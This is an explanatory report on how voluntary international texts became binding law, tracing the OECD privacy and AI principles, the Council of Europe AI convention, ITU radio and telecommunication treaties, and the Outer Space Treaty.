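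In 1978 the OECD asked a group of experts under the Australian judge Michael Kirby to draft privacy guidelines. The resulting principles applied to companies as well as governments, as the Europeans wanted. To satisfy the Americans, the text also included a promise that members would avoid privacy laws that obstructed data flows more than protection required, and it did not require members to pass a general privacy law or create a data protection authority. The OECD's Council adopted the Guidelines as a recommendation on 23 September 1980. Several members, including Australia and Canada, abstained and joined later.

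The Guidelines contain eight principles:

1. **Collection limitation:** collect personal data lawfully and fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent.
2. **Data quality:** keep the data relevant to its purpose, accurate and up to date.
3. **Purpose specification:** state the purpose no later than the time of collection.
4. **Use limitation:** don't use or disclose the data for other purposes without consent or legal authority.
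5. **Security safeguards:** protect the data against loss and unauthorised access.
6. **Openness:** let people find out what kinds of data an organisation holds, and why.
7. **Individual participation:** let people see the data about themselves and have errors corrected.
8. **Accountability:** hold whoever controls the data responsible for following the other seven.

A member could still block transfers to a country that did not substantially observe the Guidelines.

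### Did the Guidelines cause the laws?

Histories of privacy law tend to present these texts as a single sequence. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), for example, covers the OECD Guidelines first, then Convention 108 and the 1995 directive, and then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The chronology is correct, but it doesn't show that each text led to the next.

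Some laws outside Europe show direct evidence of the Guidelines' influence. Australia's parliament cited the OECD recommendation in the preamble to its Privacy Act of 1988, and New Zealand's parliament declared in 1993 that its own privacy act was in general accordance with it. Canada's 2000 law for private companies incorporates an industry code based on the Guidelines. In the United States, the Commerce Department asked companies to endorse the Guidelines voluntarily, but Congress passed no general privacy law.

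European privacy law is harder to trace to the OECD, because the Council of Europe, a 46-country organisation separate from the EU, had started earlier. Its ministers passed resolutions on private and public data banks in 1973 and 1974, and its experts began to draft a treaty in 1976. The OECD, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States sent observers to the drafting committee, and some of the same European experts worked on both texts. The treaty was essentially complete by the time the OECD adopted its Guidelines, and it opened for signature four months later, on 28 January 1981, as Convention 108.

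The OECD guidelines and Convention 108 are alike mostly because they had common drafters and sources, including a 1973 US government report on fair information practices. Their differences suggest that one was not simply copied from the other. Convention 108 gave extra protection to data on race, politics, religion and health, a category the OECD's experts could not agree on. Unlike the guidelines, it had no accountability principle.

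EU lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the 1995 directive that its principles amplified those of Convention 108, and they did not mention the OECD. They also had a practical motive, because a common market could not work well if national authorities blocked transfers of personal data between member countries. In 1989 the French data protection authority had stopped the carmaker Fiat from sending French employees' records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until the company's two offices signed a contract to protect the records.

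The accountability principle is the OECD's most likely direct contribution to European law. EU data protection authorities proposed adding it in 2010, citing the Guidelines as a precedent, and the GDPR later included it. Without the OECD, Europe would very probably still have passed privacy laws, but those of Australia, New Zealand and Canada might have been rather different.

### What made European law bite

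Convention 108 required its parties to pass national laws. Britain adopted its first data protection act in 1984 largely so that it could ratify, because British companies feared losing business with countries that already had such laws. But no international court or penalty enforces the Convention. The 1995 directive was stronger because EU courts could enforce it against member governments, but fines for companies usually stayed small. In 2018, Britain could fine Facebook only £500,000, the maximum under its old law, over data that reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

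The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €100 billion could therefore be fined up to €4 billion.

The EU has also restricted transfers of personal data since the 1995 directive. Data can move freely to a country outside the EU only if the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, a finding that the country protects data about as well as the EU does. Otherwise, companies need special contracts or another legal basis for each transfer. These restrictions give foreign governments a reason to change their laws. Japan set up an independent regulator, tightened its privacy law and accepted extra rules for European data before it received an adequacy decision in January 2019.

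The United States has declined for decades to pass a general privacy law, so the European Commission negotiated special arrangements for companies that promised to follow European principles. The EU's Court of Justice struck down the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, mainly because of American surveillance. In May 2023, shortly before a third arrangement began, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. To obtain the third arrangement, President Biden had limited some surveillance by executive order and created a body to hear Europeans' complaints.

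As with FATF's grey list, a government that fails to meet the standard exposes its companies to extra costs. The data transfer rules are also enforced through fines and a court.

### From AI principles to a legal definition

The OECD adopted its AI Principles on 22 May 2019, after about a year of work with a group of more than 50 experts. Five principles for people who build or use AI cover human well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. Another five recommendations advise governments on matters such as research and training. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) reports that all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have adopted the text.

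In June 2019, less than three weeks later, G20 ministers meeting in Tsukuba, Japan, attached the OECD's wording to their own statement. They supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. China and Russia, which are not OECD members, so endorsed the same principles as the United States. Endorsing the text did not oblige any of them to pass a law, so the quick agreement is little evidence of how much they were willing to do.

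The definition of an AI system had more effect. The OECD rewrote it in November 2023 and revised other parts of the Principles in May 2024. The EU was finishing its AI Act at the time, and the Council of Europe was negotiating its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. The definitions compare as follows:

| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 | Framework Convention, 2024 |
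|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A machine-based system | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Method | Not stated | It "infers" from its input how to produce outputs | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Effect | On "real or virtual" environments | Outputs "can influence" physical or virtual environments | As OECD 2023 | Outputs "may influence" them |
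| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | A separate sentence notes that systems vary in autonomy | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness | Not mentioned | The same separate sentence notes that systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

Borrowing from the OECD is much easier to establish for the definition of AI than for Convention 108. A post on LexBlog notes that the Framework Convention takes its definition from the OECD. EU lawmakers wrote in the AI Act's preamble that they wanted their definition to align with the work of international organisations. The OECD was not really an outside influence, though, because 22 of its 38 members are EU countries. The OECD and the European Commission also took part in the Framework Convention negotiations, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

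The small differences between the definitions can matter in court. The EU's defining sentence includes autonomy, so a system must have some independence from human control to count as AI. The OECD and Council of Europe texts mention autonomy only to describe how systems differ. The verb "infers" matters more. A credit-scoring model that has learned from past loans infers its outputs and falls under all three newer definitions, while a program that follows a fixed checklist written by bank staff normally does not.

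California and Colorado also put close variants of the definition into laws passed in 2024. California used its version again in a 2025 law on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

### Safety duties came from elsewhere

A shared definition determines which systems a law can cover, but not what their developers must do. The OECD's safety principle says that AI systems should not pose unreasonable safety risks in normal use or foreseeable misuse. In 2024 the OECD added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that threatens undue harm. The Principles specify no tests, thresholds or penalties. The OECD also runs a voluntary reporting framework for AI companies, which grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process.

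The AI Act's safety duties have other origins. The EU modelled its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, largely on its existing product safety laws. It added duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after ChatGPT made them famous. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Golpayegani and colleagues point out that an EU regulation binds private companies directly, and that the Act also applies to providers outside the EU when people use their systems' output inside it. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide revenue for prohibited uses and 3% for most other breaches.

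Even these duties have been hard to apply. The main high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready, and businesses complained about the cost. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The separate duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

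Lawmakers could adopt the definition without such a delay because it cost companies nothing by itself and was quick to copy. Safety duties cost money and need inspectors, so governments have to win support for them again at home, even if they endorsed them at the OECD.

### The Framework Convention's scope

The Council of Europe started work on an AI treaty in 2019. All 46 members helped draft it, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to the organisation's summary of the treaty. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024).

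The Framework Convention covers the design, use and retirement of AI systems when they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce such risks, and to require testing before first use "where appropriate". People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. Each party must also consider banning or suspending particular uses, but decides for itself whether to do so. LexBlog notes that the recurring phrase "adopt or maintain" allows a government to count laws it already has.

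These obligations apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a party only has to "address" the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the main chapters to them or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare which it has chosen, but can change that declaration at any time.

The declarations so far differ a good deal. According to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway will apply the main chapters to private companies, the EU will do the same by enforcing the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures.

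The treaty does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, though those activities must still respect international law. Research and development is exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of the work that most worries AI safety researchers, such as training a frontier model and experimenting with it inside a laboratory, could therefore fall outside the treaty.

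Enforcement depends on the parties' own authorities and on a Conference of the Parties, where governments discuss each other's progress. Each party must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose penalties.

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that the opt-in design makes the treaty "not especially legally binding", according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights*. That is slightly too harsh, because a party that did nothing about private companies would break the treaty, though almost any measure might satisfy the duty. Reiners also suggested that the EU had signed to "internationalise the AI Act". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was fairly open about that hope, posting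 on the day the treaty opened that the Act "goes global", Eunews reported.

### Signed by 21, ratified by two

Albania became the 21st signatory on 15 June 2026. The others are 14 more Council of Europe members, the EU, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but has not ratified.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence takes effect about three months after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members. The European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The EU then became the first to ratify, on 15 May 2026. Its ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.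 Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member to ratify on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The organisation's November list shows no further ratifications, so the convention is not in force in December 2026. Even if three more members ratified before the end of the month, it could not take effect until April 2027.

Convention 108 also had only two ratifications, from Sweden and France, 27 months after it opened, and it took another two and a half years to enter into force. But joining it helped a country's companies, because parties agreed not to block data transfers to one another on privacy grounds alone. The Framework Convention offers no equivalent benefit. Ratification would not make it easier for an American or Japanese developer to sell in the EU, because the developer would still have to follow the AI Act.

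## The ITU: binding radio rules and the split over the 2012 telecommunications treaty

The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, revises a binding treaty called the Radio Regulations every few years, and nearly every country follows it. The treaty assigns parts of the radio spectrum to uses such as broadcasting, mobile phones and satellites, and sets out how countries claim frequencies and orbits. In 2012, the ITU's members tried to update its other binding treaty, the International Telecommunication Regulations, which deals with phone and data traffic between countries. They split over the new text, and both the old and new versions are now in force.

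| | Radio Regulations | International Telecommunication Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | Protocol of the Berlin conference, August 1903 | None; they descend from binding telegraph rules of 1865 |
| Binding rule | Convention and regulations of November 1906, in force July 1908; latest revision in force January 2025 | 1988 text, in force July 1990; 2012 text, in force January 2015 |
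| States covered | Nearly all of the ITU's 194 members | Nearly all members for the 1988 text; 89 signed the 2012 text in Dubai |
| Means of enforcement | Loss of protection for a frequency; interference from others; published findings | None beyond ordinary treaty law |
| When a major power refused or left | The United States joined the 1906 convention only in 1912; Russia has not stopped jamming satellites | The United States and most of Europe kept the 1988 text |

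### Marconi and the first radio treaty

In the first years of radio, Marconi's company told its operators not to exchange messages with stations that used a competitor's equipment. Because of this rule, a Marconi station refused in 1902 to handle messages from the German liner carrying Prince Heinrich of Prussia home from the United States. Germany invited eight other countries to Berlin in August 1903, and most of them agreed on a protocol stating that coastal stations should serve every ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy, which had agreements with Marconi, did not commit to it.

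A second Berlin conference, with nearly 30 countries, made this a treaty obligation on 3 November 1906. The attached regulations set aside wavelengths for ships and made SOS the distress signal. The treaty took effect in July 1908, less than five years after the protocol.

Britain signed this time. The United States also signed, but the Senate did not approve the treaty until April 1912, when the country risked losing its place at the next radio conference, in London that summer.

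### How members revise the rules

Governments now revise the Radio Regulations every three to four years at a World Radiocommunication Conference. Each conference sets the agenda for the next one, so engineers have several years to study whether, for example, mobile phones could share a band with satellites. Regional groups of governments then agree on common proposals. The conference lasts about four weeks, and governments can vote there, but they nearly always decide by consensus.

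At the 2023 conference in Dubai, 151 countries signed the revised regulations, most of which took effect in January 2025. The next conference is due at the end of 2027, according to the ITU (2026).

The ITU's Constitution also avoids much of the usual wait for ratification. A country that signs a revision applies it provisionally from the day it takes effect, unless it objected when signing. If it says nothing for the next 36 months, the ITU treats it as having consented.

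### One satellite filing

Only governments can file with the ITU, so a satellite operator has to go through a national regulator. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to provide internet service from a geostationary satellite, one that stays above the same point on the equator, at 40° East. Kenya's regulator sends the ITU the position, frequencies, power levels and coverage area on 1 March 2027. Kenya must take account of networks that other countries filed before that date, and later applicants must take account of Kenya's.

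The ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau, its technical office for spectrum, checks the filing and publishes it, normally within four months. Other governments then have four months to respond. In the band this company wants, Kenya has to coordinate with earlier networks within 8° of its position, which includes a satellite at 43° East but not one at 50° East.

The owner of the more distant satellite can still ask to join the talks if the new signals would raise the noise in its system by more than 6%. Engineers express this noise as a temperature. If the system's noise temperature is 300 kelvin and Kenya's satellite would add 24, the increase is:

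24 ÷ 300 = 8%

The two countries, not the ITU, decide how to share the band. Their engineers might agree that Kenya's satellite will use less power, aim its beams elsewhere or leave some frequencies to its neighbour.

By 1 March 2034, seven years after the filing, the company must have a working satellite at 40° East, and it must keep one there for 90 days in a row. Kenya also has to tell the ITU who built and launched it. The Bureau then records the frequencies in the Master International Frequency Register, after which other countries must avoid causing harmful interference to them.

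If Kenya tries and fails to reach agreement with a neighbour, it can usually still have its frequencies recorded, but it must stop any harmful interference to that neighbour as soon as it learns of the problem. If Kenya misses the seven-year deadline, the Bureau cancels the filing and Kenya has to start again behind everyone who has filed since.

The first-come, first-served system favours countries that already have satellite industries. To compensate, conferences in the 1970s and 1980s reserved some orbital positions and frequencies for every country, but most commercial satellites still use that system.

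### Why countries mostly comply

The ITU cannot fine anyone or switch off a transmitter. But if two nearby satellites use the same frequency over the same area, a dish on the ground picks up both signals, and both sets of customers lose service. An operator that ignores its neighbours therefore also damages its own business.

A recorded frequency also has commercial value, because a satellite can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and lenders and insurers want to know that the operator has a recognised right to its frequencies. National regulators often ask about the ITU filing before they let a foreign satellite serve their market. A country that left the system would lose that protection for its own satellites without gaining any new spectrum.

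### Jamming and unauthorised service

These incentives don't restrain a government that wants to block a channel, because it has no use for the channel. The law is also weaker for military radio stations, because Article 48 of the ITU's Constitution leaves members free to run them as they wish and requires them to follow the interference rules only as far as possible.

In 2024 France, Sweden, Ukraine and other countries complained that transmitters in Russia were disrupting European satellites. In some cases the interference replaced television programmes, including those on a channel for babies, with Russian war propaganda. Operators traced the signals to places including Moscow and Kaliningrad. The ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a 12-member body elected by member countries that rules on such cases, called on Russia to stop. Russia denied responsibility, and the complaints continued.

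The members have kept Russia out of the ITU's elected bodies, which reduces its influence but does not stop jamming. Russia lost its seats on the Radio Regulations Board and the ITU Council, the governing body between conferences, in 2022, after invading Ukraine. In November 2026 it failed to win them back and must wait until 2030 to try again, according to ComNews' *Агония в Дохе. Почему Россия проиграла борьбу за выборные должности в МСЭ* (2026).

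The Board has had trouble with Western governments too. Iran complained that Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the American company SpaceX, was operating on its territory without a licence. In 2023 and 2024 the Board sided with Iran and asked the United States and Norway, which had made the filings for Starlink, to have the terminals in Iran switched off. Iranians kept using smuggled terminals. Many people defended the breach because enforcing the rules would have helped a government censor its citizens.

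### Paper satellites

A filing costs very little compared with a satellite, so governments can reserve orbital positions for satellites they may never launch. In 1988 Tonga began to claim 16 geostationary positions, far more than it needed, hoping to rent them out, but it eventually settled for fewer.

Recent filings are much larger. In 2021 Rwanda filed for more than 300,000 satellites. In December 2025 a Chinese institute filed for two constellations totaling more than 190,000 satellites.

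Until 2019 a single satellite could secure the rights for a whole constellation. The radio conference that year added three deadlines. After the initial seven years, an operator has two more years to launch 10% of its satellites, five to launch half and seven to launch them all. To meet the first deadline, the Chinese filings would need about 19,000 satellites in orbit by the end of 2034. If only 2,000 were in orbit by then, the ITU would cut the registered number to ten times that, or 20,000.

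The new rule limits how long an operator can keep an unrealistic plan, but for nine years a filing can still complicate everyone else's planning. The processing of filings came up again at the 2026 conference in Doha, where one of the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) called for more transparency, predictability and efficiency.

### The 1988 telecommunication rules

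Governments agreed on the International Telecommunication Regulations in Melbourne in 1988, when most countries had a state telephone monopoly. When a caller in France rang someone in Brazil, the two national companies had to divide the revenue, and the Regulations set out how to calculate the shares. They also required governments to give priority to emergency calls and allowed companies to make private arrangements outside the standard rules.

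By 2012 private companies carried most traffic under commercial contracts, and much of it went over the internet. Governments met in Dubai that December to update the treaty but disagreed about whether it should cover the internet at all.

Russia and several Arab states wanted governments to have more control over internet names and addresses. A private American organisation, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), coordinated these under a contract with the US government. Many African governments were more concerned about network security and about spam, which used up expensive bandwidth. The United States, most European governments and the large internet companies wanted to keep the internet out of the treaty. They feared that authoritarian governments would otherwise cite the treaty to justify censorship.

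### The vote in Dubai

The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, had promised that the conference would decide by consensus. Late on the night of 12 December, the chairman asked delegates to hold up their name plates to show their views on a resolution about the internet. The non-binding resolution said all governments should have an equal role in internet governance and invited them to discuss the subject at the ITU. The chairman then treated the resolution as adopted, although several delegations thought they had only taken part in an informal poll.

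The next day African governments asked for a sentence in the preamble recognising every member state's right of access to international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Sudan and Cuba, had an obvious interest in it. Iran called for a formal vote, and the sentence passed by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions. The United States announced that it would not sign the treaty, and Britain and Canada soon said the same.

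On 14 December 2012, 89 of the 144 eligible countries signed the treaty, including China, Russia, Brazil, South Korea and most of Africa and the Middle East. The United States, nearly all of Europe, Japan, Australia and India did not.

The binding text they rejected required very little of governments. They had to "endeavour" to keep their networks secure and were supposed to try to limit spam. The text explicitly excluded the content of communications, but opponents replied that a government cannot filter spam without looking at messages. Opponents also worried that later conferences might add more internet rules once the treaty had an opening for them. This was the better reason to refuse, since the clauses gave governments few powers they didn't already have at home.

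Refusing cost them almost nothing. Calls and data continued to flow under the same commercial contracts.

### Three inconclusive reviews

The 2012 text applies between countries that both accepted it, such as Russia and China, while the 1988 version applies between Russia and Germany. The ITU has set up three expert groups since 2016 to decide what to do about this, and they held a total of 16 meetings. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026) records that the third group also ended without consensus.

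Some members told the group that having two versions of the treaty caused no practical problems. Others wanted one text for everyone, as with the Radio Regulations, and said the split harmed the ITU's image. Members surveyed telephone companies in their own regions. One survey found no company that used the treaty, while another, in former Soviet countries, found companies that cited it in contracts. The results matched what each side already believed, but nobody reported that the split had harmed service.

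The group listed four options: drop the subject, set it aside until members agree on how to proceed, set up another expert group, or hold a new treaty conference to revise or abolish the Regulations. The former Soviet countries' telecommunications body wants the conference, possibly alongside an ITU standards meeting in 2028. It argues that rich countries already make technology treaties that developing countries cannot join, and that parties with no interest in the Regulations should not stop the rest from improving them. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposes a conference, warning that it could bring back the divisions of 2012. The Society belongs to the network of non-governmental bodies that would lose authority if governments took over more of the internet's management.

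The group also received a call for AI "red lines" from Hill, a non-government participant. Hill suggested new treaty wording that would require governments to make sure AI systems never had full autonomous control of critical systems in the international telecommunication network. The wording appeared only in an annex to the report.

### Voluntary standards for AI

The ITU has been more productive with its voluntary technical standards, which it calls Recommendations. It adopted Recommendation F.748.44, on how to benchmark foundation models (large general-purpose AI models), in March 2025. Its backers call it the first international standard of its kind and are building a testing system around it, as reported by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

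The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads that work. In July 2026 the ITU also started a Chinese-led group on AI in robots and other physical machines, and another on verifying the identity of AI agents. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and South Korean governments support the second group. An official from another standards body told Stokel-Walker that following international standards helps companies enter foreign markets. If governments began to require the ITU's tests for AI models sold in their countries, the standard would become binding there. American companies might resist, though, if they thought a Chinese institute had designed the tests.

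At the ITU's AI summit in Geneva that month, Tomas Lamanauskas, then the organisation's deputy head, said truly binding global frameworks for AI were essentially unachievable in the current political climate, Stokel-Walker reports. That leaves "national frameworks applied globally", such as the EU's privacy law, and the policies that companies apply to their users everywhere.

### Doha, November 2026

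The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest decision-making body, meets every four years to elect the organization's leaders and set its priorities. It met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Of the ITU's 194 members, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, the collected decisions, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The conference could have amended the ITU's founding treaties, but the United States had asked it to revise resolutions instead, and the Internet Society had not expected any treaty changes.

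The ITU already had a resolution on AI, Resolution 214, which the United States, Canada and European governments had proposed in 2022. Members submitted six proposals on it for the Doha conference, including one from the United States. *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution* (Rutkowski, 2026) describes the other five, including a joint proposal from China, India and Vietnam, as modest. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* shows that its secretariat was meanwhile asking for more money for AI work, some of which it grouped under "Standards and Policy".

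*Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the members agreed to promote the "secure and interoperable use of AI technologies", support international AI standards and help developing countries build skills. These priorities do not limit what developers may build or require anyone to test a model. They also do not cover AI governance and ethics, which governments can take to the UN's own AI panel and dialogue.

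Members also came to Doha with conflicting plans for the internet. The head of the US telecommunications agency, Arielle Roth, had promised in February to oppose any attempt to make the ITU an internet regulator, as Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026) reported. Other governments submitted proposals on domain name security, internet addresses and what networks pay each other for traffic. Some members wanted to reopen treaty negotiations on the Telecommunication Regulations, while others wanted to stop reviewing them. African governments filed an amendment to the review process two days before the conference opened, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* (2026).

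The ITU's closing announcement did not explain how members had settled any of this, and the organisation restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, CircleID reports. Members probably did not decide to call a new treaty conference, since the announcement covered subjects as minor as smart villages but did not mention one. Their next regular chance to do so is the 2030 Plenipotentiary Conference.

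## The UN: treaties on outer space and the failed ban on human cloning

The UN General Assembly turned a 1963 declaration on outer space into a treaty that took effect less than four years later. Its Moon Agreement of 1979 also became a treaty, but hardly any countries joined it. Between 2001 and 2005, the Assembly tried to negotiate a treaty against human cloning but produced only a nonbinding declaration, even though no government wanted to allow the birth of cloned babies.

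| | Outer space | The Moon | Human cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First voluntary text | Declaration of Legal Principles, December 1963 | None; work began on a treaty in 1971 | UNESCO declaration, November 1997; UN declaration, March 2005 |
| Binding rule | Outer Space Treaty, opened January 1967, in force October 1967 | Moon Agreement, opened December 1979, in force July 1984 | No UN treaty; a Council of Europe protocol, in force March 2001; national laws |
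| States covered | 118 parties | 17 parties | About two dozen under the protocol |
| Means of enforcement | Each country's own surveillance; visits to sites on the Moon | Visits and consultations | National criminal law |
| When a major power refused or left | None stayed out for good; Russia vetoed a 2024 resolution reaffirming the nuclear ban | The United States, Russia and China never joined | The United States rejected a narrow treaty; Britain and China voted against the wider declaration |

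### From nine principles to a treaty

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957. In a 1961 resolution, the General Assembly declared that international law applied in space and that no country could claim territory there. In October 1963 it passed a resolution calling on all states not to put nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, and on 13 December it passed another, the Declaration of Legal Principles.

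President Johnson proposed a treaty on outer space in May 1966, three months after a Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing on the Moon. According to *A Celestial Magna Carta*, a chapter in a history of American space diplomacy, officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before any astronauts arrived. The General Assembly approved the text that December, and the US Senate approved it in April 1967 by 88 votes to 0. The treaty needed only five ratifications, but the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had to be among them. It took effect on 10 October 1967, when all three completed their ratifications. According to Orbital Radar, it now has 118 parties.

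The drafters took much of the treaty from the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Legal Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1963), often word for word. The treaty text in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* compares with it as follows:

| Subject | 1963 principle | 1967 article | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of all | 1 | I | "All mankind" became "all countries", whatever their level of development |
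| Freedom to explore | 2 | I | Adds access to all areas of celestial bodies and freedom of research |
| No territorial claims | 3 | II | Nothing of substance |
| International law applies | 4 | III | Nothing of substance |
| Responsibility for private companies | 5 | VI | Nothing of substance |
| Consultation before harmful activities | 6 | IX | Adds a duty to avoid contaminating the Earth and other celestial bodies |
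| Control and ownership of spacecraft | 7 | VIII | Extends to objects on celestial bodies |
| Liability for damage | 8 | VII | Covers damage to other parties, not to every foreign state |
| Help for astronauts | 9 | V | Adds duties on astronauts to help each other and on states to report dangers |
| Nuclear weapons in space | None | IV | New; taken from the October 1963 resolution |
| Military bases and weapons tests on the Moon | None | IV | New; modelled on the 1959 Antarctic Treaty |
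| Watching launches, sharing information, visiting Moon stations | None | X–XII | New, with many qualifications |

The Declaration set out principles by which states "should be guided", while the treaty sets out what its parties "shall" do. Article VI, the most important for companies, makes each government responsible for its private operators in space and requires it to authorise and supervise them. This is a large part of why countries have their own licensing rules for satellites and launches.

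### Two drafts and a trade

The United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty on 16 June 1966. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later recalled that the two sides already agreed on about 80% of the content when talks opened in Geneva the next month. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, but the United States soon accepted the Soviet proposal to cover all of space.

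Two disputes took longer to settle. The United States wanted "full access at all times" to other countries' stations on the Moon, while the Soviet Union would accept only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also wanted any country that hosted an American satellite-tracking station to offer the Soviet Union the same access. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. The Soviet Union eventually dropped this demand, and the United States accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

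The United States and the Soviet Union could settle most of the Outer Space Treaty's text between themselves because no other country was close to putting a weapon in orbit or a person on the Moon. Brazil succeeded in moving the promise about benefiting all countries from the preamble to Article I, where it binds the parties, but the treaty doesn't define what it requires. India wanted the treaty to ban conventional weapons in space as well, but didn't succeed.

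### A ban on weapons that neither side wanted

Bombs in orbit were of little use to either government. A declassified paper released by the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, quotes Roswell Gilpatric, President Kennedy's deputy secretary of defense: "We have no program to place any weapons of mass destruction into orbit." A bomb on a satellite would have cost more and been less accurate than one on an ordinary missile. *The Cosmic Bomb*, another chapter of the same history, records that American bombardment satellites never got beyond the design stage and that the Soviet Union never orbited a warhead.

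The Soviets wanted a missile that would enter orbit and come down before completing a full orbit, so that it could approach the United States from the south, where there were no early-warning radars. Its first fully successful test took place two days before they signed the treaty. The American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the weapon was legal because it did not complete a full orbit. Some officials at NASA and the State Department considered it a clear violation, but the administration did not want to damage the treaty over a weapon it thought inferior.

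The treaty also left out spy satellites, conventional anti-satellite weapons and nuclear missiles that merely pass through space. General Earle Wheeler, the top US military officer, assured the Senate that the treaty would not restrict American military work in space and would probably lead it to double. The historian Walter McDougall later called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space.

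A rule can make it harder for governments to change their minds later, even if they gave up little by accepting it. But the absence of nuclear weapons from orbit is weak evidence that the Outer Space Treaty restrained anyone, since the United States and the Soviet Union had both lost interest in putting them there before they signed. The treaty is therefore a poor precedent for limits on frontier AI, which the United States and China both want to build, even as they hold talks about its risks.

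### No inspections in orbit

President Eisenhower insisted on verification when he proposed a ban in 1960. *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) uses declassified files to explain why his successor, Kennedy, dropped that demand. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban. They feared that foreign inspectors would expose the secret spy satellite programme, and they doubted that anyone could find a small warhead. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether the United States needed to insist on inspection. In September 1963 an American official privately told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would not insist on it, and the Soviet foreign minister soon proposed the ban in public.

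The resulting treaty provides for no inspections in Earth orbit, where the ban matters most. Article XII opens stations on the Moon to visitors but does not apply to satellites. Article X lets a country ask to watch another's launch, but the other country only has to consider the request. According to the State Department's history, American officials judged their tracking systems good enough to detect launches and devices in orbit. But tracking cannot show what is inside an object, and a programme to inspect satellites in orbit lost its funding before its first mission. Deputy Defense Secretary Cyrus Vance admitted to senators that the Soviets could orbit a few warheads unnoticed, but argued that so few would not be a significant threat.

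A nuclear explosion in space would do more harm today than in July 1962, when an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit. Much of the world's navigation and communication now depends on thousands of satellites. In 2024 the White House said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, which President Putin denied. *Who Owns the Moon?*, published in The Space Review, recounts that Japan and the United States, with more than 60 co-sponsors, asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. Russia vetoed the resolution, arguing that it should have covered all weapons in space.

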